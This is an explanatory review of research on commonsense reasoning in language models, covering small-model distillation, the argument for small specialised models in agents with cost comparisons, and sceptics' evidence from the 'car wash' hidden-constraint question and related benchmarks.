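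### Other ways of teaching a small model

Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *I2D2*, tried to manage without a large teacher. Their model, GPT-2 XL, had to write *generics*, general statements such as "birds can fly". Left alone, it tends to ramble or tell stories. So the researchers gave it openings like "Generally, a bicycle has" and searched for continuations that were both probable and short, by maximising

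P(y | x) − λ × (number of rules that y breaks).

Here x is the opening, y the continuation and λ the size of the penalty. The rules allow at most one function word, such as "of" or "in", and no connectives, such as "although". A critic trained on about 12,000 human-labelled statements then discarded the generated statements it judged false, and GPT-2 XL trained on the rest. Over two rounds of this, the share of its unfiltered statements that were true rose from 45 to 58 and then to 62 per cent. After filtering by the critic, over 90 per cent of the final collection was accurate, compared with at most 82 per cent for GPT-3. The method still depended partly on GPT-3, which had supplied most of the 39,000 concepts that the statements were about. Accurate statements can also be of little use, as with the published example "A board game can be fun".

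Vera, a model with about 5 billion parameters that Choi and her colleagues released in 2023, rates how plausible a statement is on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't generate text. The team trained it on about 7 million statements, which they made by turning the questions in 19 existing datasets into true and false sentences and adding entries from two knowledge bases. Vera can serve as a ready-made critic, and the team found it useful for catching false everyday statements by ChatGPT. A small model can thus check what a large one writes, which is a more modest role than the one small models have in Choi's main argument. Vera's training data came largely from the same kinds of tests that researchers usually use to measure common sense, so it has an advantage on those tests that it wouldn't have in ordinary conversation.

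Microsoft's phi-1.5, also from 2023, is a general language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers picked about 20,000 topics and had existing language models write roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-style text about them, much of it meant to teach common sense. They added 7 billion tokens from an earlier project on computer code. Microsoft reported that phi-1.5 scored 73 per cent on WinoGrande and 53 on Social IQa, compared with 69 and 48 for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Phi-1.5's WinoGrande score is slightly above the one DeepMind reported for Gopher, a model 200 times larger. On PIQA, phi-1.5 was about level with Llama 2, and on HellaSwag it was 9 points behind. Microsoft never released the synthetic text, so outsiders can't check how closely it resembles the tests on which phi-1.5 did well.

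Of these systems, phi-1.5 comes closest to what Choi predicted, because it can answer ordinary questions as well as complete triples.

### Keeping synthetic data varied

When a model writes its own training examples, it tends to repeat itself, as GPT-3 did with feelings. Choi's more recent work includes Prismatic Synthesis, a method meant to prevent this. She described it on The TWIML AI Podcast using the example of difficult mathematics problems.

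The teacher is a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which writes a large batch of problems with solutions. The next step is to find out which of them would teach a model the same thing. Wording is a poor guide to this, because a question about two pipes filling a tank can need exactly the same reasoning as one about two painters and a wall. So the researchers take a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and compute, for each example, the gradient

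g = ∇_θ [−log p(solution | problem)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient is a long list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how the error on this example would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training uses gradients to decide how to adjust the parameters. If two examples have similar gradients, training on either would change the model in nearly the same way, so there is little point in keeping both.

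A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the examples into clusters with similar gradients. The researchers throw away most of the examples in crowded clusters and keep the unusual ones. They put some of those into the next prompt to steer the teacher towards less familiar problems, and repeat the process until they have a million examples. According to Choi, training on these worked better than training on a million examples from the full R1, which is about 20 times larger than the teacher they used.

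These results are for mathematical reasoning, and it isn't obvious how to use the method for common sense. The gradient step should still work, since gradients can be computed for any text. Checking the answers would be harder. The researchers had the model solve each problem several times and kept the problem only if the final answers agreed. But a request for everyday advice may have several good answers, and a model can be wrong in the same way every time. If GPT-4 had answered "30 hours" on each attempt at the clothes question, the error would have passed this check.

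The TWIML AI Podcast also covers *reinforcement as a pretraining objective*, a way of teaching models to reason during pre-training. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next word of a text, and gets a reward if the thought makes the correct word more probable than it would have been without one. Choi says that models trained this way reasoned better than ordinary ones, even when both used the same amount of computation, and that the advantage remained after further training. Here too, the tests measured reasoning in general.

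Choi seems to have changed her position on fixing a model's mistakes by adding similar examples to its training data. She objected to this in 2023, but in 2026 she said that generative AI currently works this way, and that developers should make sure the training data covers every sort of case a model might have to handle. Prismatic Synthesis does this systematically. She is still disappointed that generative AI works this way and hopes for a method that can learn from far less data, as people do, but she says nobody has found one yet.

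### Dependence on larger models

The scaling view's objection that somebody has to build the large models first applies to phi-1.5 and to symbolic knowledge distillation. It applies much less to COMET, which learned from training data that people wrote, or to I2D2. Even symbolic knowledge distillation may not need a very large teacher. West and colleagues also tried GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion. Before any filtering, raters accepted about 72 per cent of the triples from each, 6 percentage points fewer than from GPT-3. A large teacher also has to generate the training data only once, after which anyone can train on it.

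Dependence on a teacher model is more of a problem for Choi's aim of giving more people access. West and colleagues needed OpenAI's permission to release the triples that GPT-3 generated. Teachers that anyone can download, such as R1, largely remove that obstacle, though a well-funded company still trained R1. Small students may also struggle to learn from the long chains of thought that the best current teachers produce.

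### Narrow tasks and old opponents

COMET and the distilled students only complete triples. They can't hold a conversation or follow instructions. West and colleagues left physical and temporal common sense to future work, and both matter for the clothes question.

These experiments also measure something different from what went wrong in the mistakes that motivate Choi's argument. GPT-4 could presumably have explained how washing lines work, so its mistake about the clothes was probably a failure to use what it knew rather than a lack of facts. The raters in the ATOMIC studies judged whether a single inference was plausible, and they could accept it even if it was only sometimes true. This tests commonsense knowledge much more than commonsense reasoning. COMET might well produce the right fact about a trip to the car wash if given the right event and relation, but another program would have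 to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. Bar-Hillel raised much the same difficulty about McCarthy's program.

Researchers have built therapy chatbots, story generators and other programs on top of COMET. Choi's group used a similar textbook of moral judgements to train a model called Delphi. Knowledge of this kind is therefore useful as a component, but it falls short of general common sense.

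The large models in these comparisons are old as well. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and I2D2 was compared with an early version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The papers therefore can't show how a small specialist would compare with a model from 2026, and a 12-point lead over GPT-3 would probably disappear against a newer model. The age of the large models doesn't affect how much each small model improved on its own starting point. GPT-2 XL went from 45 to 87.5 per cent with the same number of parameters, so good teaching can make up for a great deal of size on a well-defined task.

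However, large models can learn from the same material. Choi told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT had been trained on her lab's collection of everyday knowledge, because the lab had put it on the internet.

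## The view that small specialised models suffice for most work

Even if large models always know more about everyday life than small ones, the difference may not matter for most of the work people give language models. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue this for *agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, for example by searching the web, reading files and running other software.

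Each request that an agent sends to a model is a *call*. An agent may make dozens of calls during a single conversation about a late delivery. One call might classify the complaint, and another might find the order number in an email. Developers usually send all of these calls to one large general-purpose model. Belcak and colleagues think small models should be the default, with large ones reserved for the calls that need them.

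### The argument

The first premise of this view is that most of an agent's calls to a language model are narrow and repetitive. Developers write long instructions to keep the model to a small part of what it can do. Versatility can be a drawback, because the software that reads the answer usually expects one exact format and a general model will occasionally use another.

Thoughtworks' *How Jev can help improve the efficiency of RAG pipelines* traces a user's question through a document-search system that the firm is building for a client. The system called the model many times, but only one call produced text for the user to read, and all the others were used to make decisions. This is only one question in one system, though the pattern is what we would expect if the premise is true.

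Companies now sell models that only make such decisions. In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, which can't write text. A developer gives it some material, a question and a fixed list of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. According to AI Central's *The Decision Engine*, six more companies, including OpenAI, released something similar within three weeks. Microsoft followed in October (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*).

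Choi's objection to multiple-choice benchmarks applies here too, because someone has to think of the possible answers first. A developer can do that for a familiar job like sorting support tickets, but is then supplying some of the common sense that the model would otherwise need.

The second premise is that small models handle these calls well enough. Belcak and colleagues cite scores on common-sense tests as a sign of basic understanding, along with scores for coding, following instructions and using software tools. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common sense and code while running about 15 times faster. An 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o at using tools. These figures come from the models' own developers, who had reason to choose flattering comparisons. Still, the premise is a weaker claim than Choi's, because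 it only requires a small model to be good enough at one job, as COMET was at completing triples.

The third premise is that small models take fewer resources to run and adapt. Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed for a model with 70 to 175 billion. Most of this saving comes from the difference in size, but the ratio overstates it for the many newer large models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

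Adapting a small model takes a few hours on a GPU, so a developer can correct its behaviour overnight. A company can also run it on its own machines, which PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* presents as the main attraction for banks.

Belcak and colleagues estimated what share of the model calls in three open-source agents small models could take over. They put it at 60 per cent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 per cent for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70 per cent for Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen. They based these estimates on what each agent does and did not test them by replacing the calls. The calls they left to large models include those for planning, keeping track of a long conversation and dealing with unexpected errors.

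### Replacing a large model's calls

Belcak and colleagues also describe how a company could switch to small models. Suppose its agent uses a large model to answer customers' emails. The company first records the agent's calls to the model, including each prompt and response, but not direct conversation with users. When it has 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it removes names, account details and other private information.

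Next, a clustering program groups similar calls. One group might contain requests to classify an email, and another requests to extract an order number. The company picks a small model for each group and fine-tunes it on the recorded examples, sometimes by distillation from the large model. It then keeps recording calls and periodically retrains the small models and the *router*, the component that assigns each call to a model.

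This resembles symbolic knowledge distillation, except that the examples come from the company's real work. Belcak and colleagues suggest filtering the examples by whether the whole task succeeded, instead of using a critic. That should remove many of the large model's mistakes, but it can't supply cases the records don't contain. Perhaps very few of 100,000 emails depend on something the customer took for granted and didn't mention, so a small model trained on them would get little practice at noticing such assumptions. Narrow fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside its task.

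### A small model that directs larger ones

An agent can send each call to a different model, so it doesn't have to rely on small models alone. Belcak and colleagues describe a mixed design in which a large model directs the work and hands simple pieces to small ones. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and falling back on large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgement.

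In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) put the small model in charge instead. They trained Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model, to work on problems by calling other models and tools. In each of up to 50 turns, it writes some reasoning, chooses a tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a program that runs code, models specialised in mathematics, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model.

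The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it with reinforcement learning on an existing set of reasoning questions and about 4,000 new tasks, which language models had written for ten simulated settings such as travel and finance. Orchestrator makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt τ gets the reward

R(τ) = P · M(τ) if it solves the task, and 0 if it doesn't.

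M(τ) is a list of numbers recording whether the attempt succeeded, how little money and time it used, and how often it called each tool. The researchers rescale each number to run from 0 to 1 across the attempts. P gives the weight the user puts on each item.

Suppose a user gives success and low cost a weight of 1 each and ignores everything else. One attempt solves the task for 10 cents, another solves it for 30 cents, and a third fails after spending 20. The first gets 1 for success and 1 for being cheapest, so its reward is 2. The second gets 1 for success and 0 for cost, so its reward is 1. The third gets 0, since a failed attempt earns nothing however cheap it was. Training then compares each reward with the group's average,

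A(τ) = (R(τ) − mean) / standard deviation,

which gives about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The model becomes more likely to repeat the first attempt and less likely to repeat the third.

Su and colleagues tested Orchestrator on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level academic questions, FRAMES consists of questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. The costs below are averages per question on HLE and FRAMES, in US cents. "Basic tools" are search, code and functions such as looking up a flight.

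| Model in charge | What it could call | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 | basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Orchestrator | basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

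Orchestrator scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with basic tools, at less than a third of the cost and in less than half the time. Its lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful because OpenAI reported a score of 84.2 for GPT-5, which the researchers couldn't reproduce.

Much of Orchestrator's success comes from the models it calls. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B's score on HLE rose from 4.7 to 30.6 once it could call larger models. Training added 6.5 points. It had a larger effect on cost, which fell by two thirds because the untrained model called GPT-5 about six times per task, while Orchestrator called it fewer than two times. When the researchers replaced the models with others not used in its training, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Orchestrator's HLE score dropped to 22.0 and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still did better than the other models they tested as orchestrators of the same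 set.

Choosing which model to call is a separate skill, however. GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models, apparently because it passed too much work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Orchestrator also learned to follow users' preferences, such as an employee's wish to keep confidential files on the company's own server. Users stated their preferences in these tests, so the tests don't show whether Orchestrator would notice an unstated constraint.

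### Noeri and Nvidia

Choi was one of the ToolOrchestra researchers. In November 2026 she and Carlos Guestrin, another Stanford computer scientist, launched a company called Noeri with $110 million from investors. In its launch announcement, Noeri cites her work on small models that direct other models as a foundation of its technology.

Noeri offers companies AI systems that keep improving as they work. Its software studies a customer's data and procedures, then proposes changes to the instructions, the tools, the choice of model for each step and sometimes the models themselves. A person has to approve each change. The company claims that specialising systems in this way gives better results at lower cost.

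The public evidence for this is thin. Dina (2026), in *Stanford professors’ AI lab Noeri launches with $110m, backed by Nvidia*, reports Choi's account of a project with Stanford microbiologists and immunologists, in which a small model that had learned to use other models beat GPT-5 on the team's work. GPT-5 was more than a year old by then. Inc. Russia points out that Noeri has presented no independent comparison and hasn't disclosed its revenue, its number of paying customers or any results from deployments. In *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri promises to measure gains on each customer's own work instead of a public benchmark. That is sensible for customers, but it means outsiders can't check the results.

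Noeri and its investor Nvidia both profit if businesses come to believe in specialised models. Belcak and several of his co-authors work at Nvidia, as do most of the ToolOrchestra researchers. Two of the model families that Belcak and colleagues cite as evidence are Nvidia's, and so is the software they mention for running small models efficiently. Nvidia also funds several companies that release models for anyone to download, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* notes that the spread of such models would keep Nvidia's chips and software at the centre of the industry.

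Nvidia's interests are mixed, since it also sells the chips that large models run on. Belcak and colleagues say the views in their paper are their own. But many of the people arguing for small models stand to gain from doing so, which makes the lack of independent tests more of a problem.

### What 1,000 calls cost

Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 calls to classify support tickets. Each ticket and its instructions total 2,000 tokens, and a large model replies with 200 tokens, most of them reasoning.

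Large models' prices vary widely, so this example assumes $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For the small model, it uses the list price AI Central gives for Jev, which is $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. The small model reads all 1,000 tickets, settles 900 and escalates the other 100 to the large model.

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Large model answers all 1,000 | $9.00 |
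| Small model reads all 1,000 | $0.08 |
| Large model answers the 100 escalated tickets | $0.90 |
| Total for the mixed design | $0.98 |

The mixed design saves about $8, or 89 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining cost is for the escalated tickets, so a cheaper small model would save little more. Escalating 50 tickets unnecessarily would add only 45 cents.

Tickets that the small model should have escalated, but didn't, can cost much more. Suppose it gets 27 of its 900 tickets wrong that the large model would have got right, which is 3 per cent. The $8 saving then covers about 30 cents per mistake. If someone earning $30 an hour has to put each mistake right, the saving is gone once that takes more than 36 seconds. In general, the mixed design is cheaper when

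w × c < (1 − e) × L − s,

where w is the share of all calls that the small model wrongly keeps, c is the cost of each resulting mistake, e is the share escalated, and L and s are the prices of a call to the large and the small model.

A small model's price matters less than how often it fails to flag decisions it can't make reliably, and how much harm results. Sending a ticket to the wrong queue is easy to fix, but refunding the wrong customer may not be. Smith makes a similar point about the new decision models, warning that making a wrong decision faster isn't progress.

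### Unusual cases

Critics reply that general understanding helps even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues discuss a version of this objection which holds that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any language task. They answer that developers can fine-tune the small model for the task, or let it reason for longer, since its tokens cost less. They add that an agent breaks complex problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding helps little.

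Fine-tuning is the better of these answers, given how much it improved COMET, although a company can often fine-tune a large model too. Breaking a problem down only works if the system doing it understands the whole problem. For example, an agent could split the question of whether to walk or drive to the car wash into two simple tasks, finding the distance and deciding whether people usually walk that far. A small model could get both right, and the agent would still recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

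The same question shows why it is hard to decide when to escalate to a larger model. It is short, concerns everyday life, and looks like thousands of easier questions about short distances, so a router that judges difficulty by appearance will send it to the small model. Developers can have the small model escalate whenever the probability it assigns to its best answer falls below a threshold such as 90 per cent. This works if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that answers assigned 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten. But a model that misses a hidden constraint can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, in which case the question is not escalated.

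Early tests show that decision models do worse on difficult decisions than on ordinary ones. In *Decisions Are All You Need*, Reini tested a model with 1.9 billion parameters on 231 decisions from a public benchmark. It got all 48 easy decisions right, 64 of the 72 standard ones, and 63 of the 111 hard ones. Running it cost about 2.5 cents per 1,000 decisions. Reini wrote the paper for Snowflake, a data company that sells the computing the model ran on and has invested in Noeri, so bias probably doesn't explain the poor result on hard decisions.

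In *Routing with Jev, Laya and LangChain4j Agentic, part 2*, Dubois (2026) used Jev to direct requests in a demonstration car-rental assistant. Jev sent clear requests to the right specialist program on the first try, but ambiguous ones went badly. Dubois traced this to his design, which could pass a request to only one specialist, and changed the questions he put to Jev so that several could respond. His fix depended on a person noticing that one message can contain more than one request.

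Small models can also pass too many questions to a large model. In Snowflake's *Thinking Fast and Slow*, a decision model chose between showing a customer a stored help article and passing the question to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a large model. Answering took 78 milliseconds when it chose the article, compared with 1.4 seconds for Sonnet. For another question, it chose Sonnet in all 15 attempts, although a second decision model chose the stored article every time. Snowflake used only three questions, all made up, so the test is weak evidence of how often either outcome would occur in practice.

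### Shared hardware and falling prices

Large providers have a cost advantage that does not show up in a comparison of model sizes. They can keep their machines busy by serving many customers on them, while a company running its own small model also pays for idle time. In Reini's test, a decision cost about twice as much when one program was using the machine as when eight were. The company also has to pay people to keep the system running. Belcak and colleagues accept that this is a serious objection and that the answer depends on the case. However, providers of small models can also share machines between customers, as the low price of Jev suggests.

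Prices for large providers' models are also falling. Mint reports that OpenAI and other American companies have recently cut the price of some of their best models. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, French-Owen (2026) describes a task in which a model researches a person online and builds them a personal news page. The task used to cost him about $1 and now costs about 10 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI hasn't published Luna's size, so the saving may support the case for small models or only the case for large providers' models. French-Owen still almost always uses the most expensive models for coding.

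If the large model in the ticket example became ten times cheaper, sending it all 1,000 tickets would cost 90 cents. The mixed design would cost 17 cents, saving 73 cents with 27 mistakes, or less than 3 cents per mistake. A company might then prefer to pay for the large model and avoid maintaining two. The small model could still be worth using if there were millions of calls a day or if mistakes did little harm.

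In 2024 the start-up Arcee AI was selling small models for tasks such as answering tax questions. Its co-founder Mark McQuade said in OODA Loop's *As AI Costs Surge, Investors Embrace Less-Is-More Data Strategy* (2024) that 99 per cent of business uses probably don't require knowing who won an Olympic gold medal in 1968. But in late 2025, Mint reports, Arcee bet much of its remaining cash on building the strongest downloadable model it could.

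Compression may also let small devices run larger models. Entrepreneur's *A Startup Says It Shrunk an AI Model by 93%* reports PrismML's claim that it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54 gigabytes to under 4, or little more than one bit per parameter, so that it runs on an iPhone. Analysts say the claim still needs testing in real use. If it holds up, a device that now runs only models of under 10 billion parameters could run one with far more room for general knowledge, and its owner would have less need for a specialised model.

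## The view that models know common-sense facts but do not reason with them

Sceptics doubt that language models reliably use everyday facts, even when they have room to store more of them. Like Choi, they observe that people rarely write down what everyone knows, but they conclude that a model trained on text mostly learns which answers usually go with which words. This works for most questions, because most resemble ones that people have answered before, but it fails when an unstated fact changes the answer to a familiar-looking question.

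Two of the best-known sceptics, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, made this argument about GPT-3 soon after its release. They wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) that it had learned how people use words in relation to other words, but had not learned about the world. In one of their tests, a dinner party host has to get a table through a doorway that is too narrow for it. Most people would tip the table on its side or take its legs off. GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. The words all suit the topic, but the plan wouldn't work because a table saw is a fixed machine that can't cut a hanging door.

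Examples like this show that a model can fail, but not how often. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that they had designed their questions to be difficult and had dropped the ones that AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, answered sensibly. Published failures also go out of date. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a spurious correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had once given absurd explanations for the correlation, but now replied every time that there was no known reason. This raised the suspicion that OpenAI was correcting individual answers, which would improve GPT-3's record on published questions without improving its reasoning.

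In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that language itself limits what models can understand. They think much of what people know is know-how, which people and animals acquire by acting in the world. They reject the old philosophical idea that knowing something means having the right sentence in mind and seeing how it connects to others. Sentences help readers who already have the know-how. For example, advice on carrying a full cup of coffee upstairs is useful to someone who has carried cups before. A system trained only on words has the advice but not the experience, so they expect its understanding to remain shallow however much text it is trained on.

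LeCun still holds this view. In April 2026 he told an audience that language models' ability to manipulate language fools people into thinking the models are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He also has a commercial interest in the question, as he is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is working on an alternative (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

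### Absent or unused knowledge

Some sceptics claim that models lack common-sense knowledge because text doesn't contain it or can't convey it. Browning and LeCun come close to saying this. Others make the weaker claim that models have the knowledge but often fail to apply it, which is nearer to what Davis and Marcus now argue.

If models lack common-sense knowledge, they need another source for it, such as video or physical experience, but if they have it and don't use it, better training or instructions might be enough. In the second case, small models could improve a great deal without storing more facts.

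To tell whether a model lacks a fact or just isn't using it, a tester can ask for the fact on its own and then ask for a decision that depends on it. A model that gets both wrong probably lacks the fact, while one that gets only the decision wrong has the fact but isn't using it.

### The car wash question

The car wash example comes from a post on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026. A user wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" He had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's assistant the same question, and all four said to walk.

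Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service, then tried the question on 53 of them. Wunderlich describes the test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On the first attempt, 11 models chose "drive". Opper asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and the other 15 gave mixed answers. Opper benefits if models look unreliable, because it also sells tools for supplying them with extra context, which Wunderlich recommends as a remedy. But the test is simple, and Opper published the answers for others to check.

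The five consistent models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a cheap model from an earlier generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer and more capable than Flash Lite, was right only four times out of ten. Opper published its results four days after the original post, so it is very unlikely that any of the five had trained on the question.

Many people also get it wrong. The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 per cent said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. The respondents had two buttons and no context, so some may have answered carelessly or suspected a trick.

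The models' written reasoning reveals more than their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but did not use this fact and chose "walk". Perplexity's Sonar got the right answer on its first attempt, but argued badly that walking burns calories and that producing food takes more energy than driving 50 metres. In the next ten attempts it made much the same argument and concluded each time that the user should walk. A right answer to this question is therefore weak evidence that a model has considered that the car must be at the wash.

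### Beyond a single question

Models have the same problem with questions that don't involve car washes. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 short brainteasers in 20 categories. In one, the internet connection is down, and the user asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3 per cent right, and GPT-4o got 39.7. Questions with an implicit physical constraint, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock where a boat needs repairs, were among the hardest, and the models averaged 40 per cent on them. Extended thinking raised overall scores by only about three points.

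BrainBench has only five questions in each category and no human scores for comparison. Its results also partly support the scaling view, since GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a larger set, with 142 questions in which a hidden constraint applies. They sorted the constraints into five kinds, including *presence* (an object, like the car, has to be at the destination), whether a tool can do the job, whether a business offers the service, and whether it is open. Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 84 per cent overall but only 61.5 per cent on presence constraints, while every other kind averaged above 80. The models thus answered most questions about hidden constraints correctly, and the car wash question belongs to the kind on which they had the lowest accuracy.

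Models make more errors when the cue for the wrong answer is stronger. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios in three versions each. Accuracy was 84 per cent when the cue was weak, such as a car wash two miles away, and 70 per cent when it was strong, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door. The hidden constraint was the same in all three versions, so differences in what the models know can't explain the drop in accuracy.

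### Supplying facts or stating the goal

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested more directly whether missing facts were the cause in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Jo changed the distance in the car wash question to 100 metres and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions.

| Instructions before the question | Said "drive" |
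|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Facts about the user, including that her car is parked in her driveway | 6 of 20 |
| Write down the situation, task, action and result before answering | 17 of 20 |
| Both | 19 of 20 |

Making the model write down the task helped far more than telling it where the car was, even though writing down the task gave it no new facts. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. This description then shaped the rest of the answer.

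Jo also replied to the wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no special instructions, the model then corrected itself in 95 per cent of cases. The question strongly hints at the right answer, but the model could hardly have corrected itself if it had not learned that a car has to be at the car wash.

The improvement mostly disappeared when the exercise was part of a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same writing exercise to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered "drive" in all 100 attempts. Jo then placed the exercise inside more than 60 lines of instructions from a real interview-coaching product. The model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The instructions include one to lead with specifics, which Jo thinks led the model to answer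 before it had reasoned. One response began by recommending walking and then worked out correctly that the car had to be there.

Jo's experiments cover one question and two closely related models. As in most tests of this kind, "drive" is always the right answer, so an instruction that only made the model more inclined to say "drive" would appear to improve its reasoning.

### Changing the distance

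Li and colleagues designed their main experiments to remove this ambiguity. They first took seven models that anyone can download, with between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters. Instead of having the models write an answer, they computed how strongly each one leaned towards "walk" as its next word:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

The score is positive when the model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.2 means that the model gives "walk" about nine times the probability of "drive".

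They then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk when the shop is near and drive when it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance. If the hidden constraint decided the answer, a model's car wash score would stay below zero throughout. Instead, the two sets of scores followed curves of much the same shape, with the car wash curve somewhat lower:

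s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a negative number that differs between models.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Shortest distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
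| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the preference for walking scores 4.6 for the coffee shop ten metres away and 2.7 for the car wash. Mentioning the car moved the model about two points towards driving, but a shift of more than 4.6 was needed for it to choose driving. The preference for walking weakens as the distance grows, and at three kilometres a two-point shift is enough to change the choice.

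GPT-OSS-120B favours driving at every distance, but Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't treat the constraint any differently than other models do. Its car wash curve also slopes downwards, and the constraint shifts the curve by only 2.5 points on average. The model gets the question right because it has little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten metres away. In Opper's test, where the models had to give their reasoning, it was right only once in ten attempts.

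Model size doesn't predict these results well. The smallest model has the strongest preference for walking, but the 14-billion-parameter model does worse than the 8-billion one, and the 32-billion one favours driving only once the destination is two kilometres away.

The experiment has some limits. The models had no chance to reason before answering, so the scores measure an immediate inclination. Some slope is also reasonable, because there are two good reasons to drive ten kilometres but only one to drive ten metres. And the shift is less constant than the formula suggests. For Qwen3-8B, it averages 4.9 points but is nearly 9 at ten metres.

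Li and colleagues found similar curves for a trip to a petrol station and a trip to replace a flat tyre. The tyre is a poor example because driving on a flat one can be a bad idea, and their own list of constraints includes this as something a person can't do. In another experiment, they varied the price at a cheap business that couldn't provide the service the user needed. The curves again had similar shapes, but the constraint was strong enough that five of six models chose correctly at every price.

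### Pairs of questions and selectivity

The researchers then wrote pairs of questions that could be given to any model, including those whose probabilities are not public. The two questions in each pair differ by only a few words, but a hidden constraint applies to only one of them. In one question, for example, the user has to move a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and in the other, a lamp. For the car wash, the equivalent would be going there to buy a gift card, which doesn't require a car.

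Five people judged each version independently. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and the change of wording reversed that answer. Of 141 candidate pairs, 100 passed. The researchers gave each version to ten models seven times, with two options to choose from.

*Selectivity* measures how much more often a model picks the constrained action when the hidden constraint applies than when it doesn't:

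S = pA − pR.

Here pA is the probability that the model picks the constrained action (such as driving) when the constraint applies, and pR is the same probability when the researchers have removed the constraint. A model that always picks the action when the constraint applies and never picks it otherwise scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always outputs "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get full marks on a test where the constraint always applies.

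Claude Opus 4.6 has a pA of 1.00, so it never missed a constraint that applied. Its pR is 0.18, meaning it also picked the constrained action in 18 per cent of cases where there was no reason to. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The last column of the table gives pA for the 16 questions about presence.

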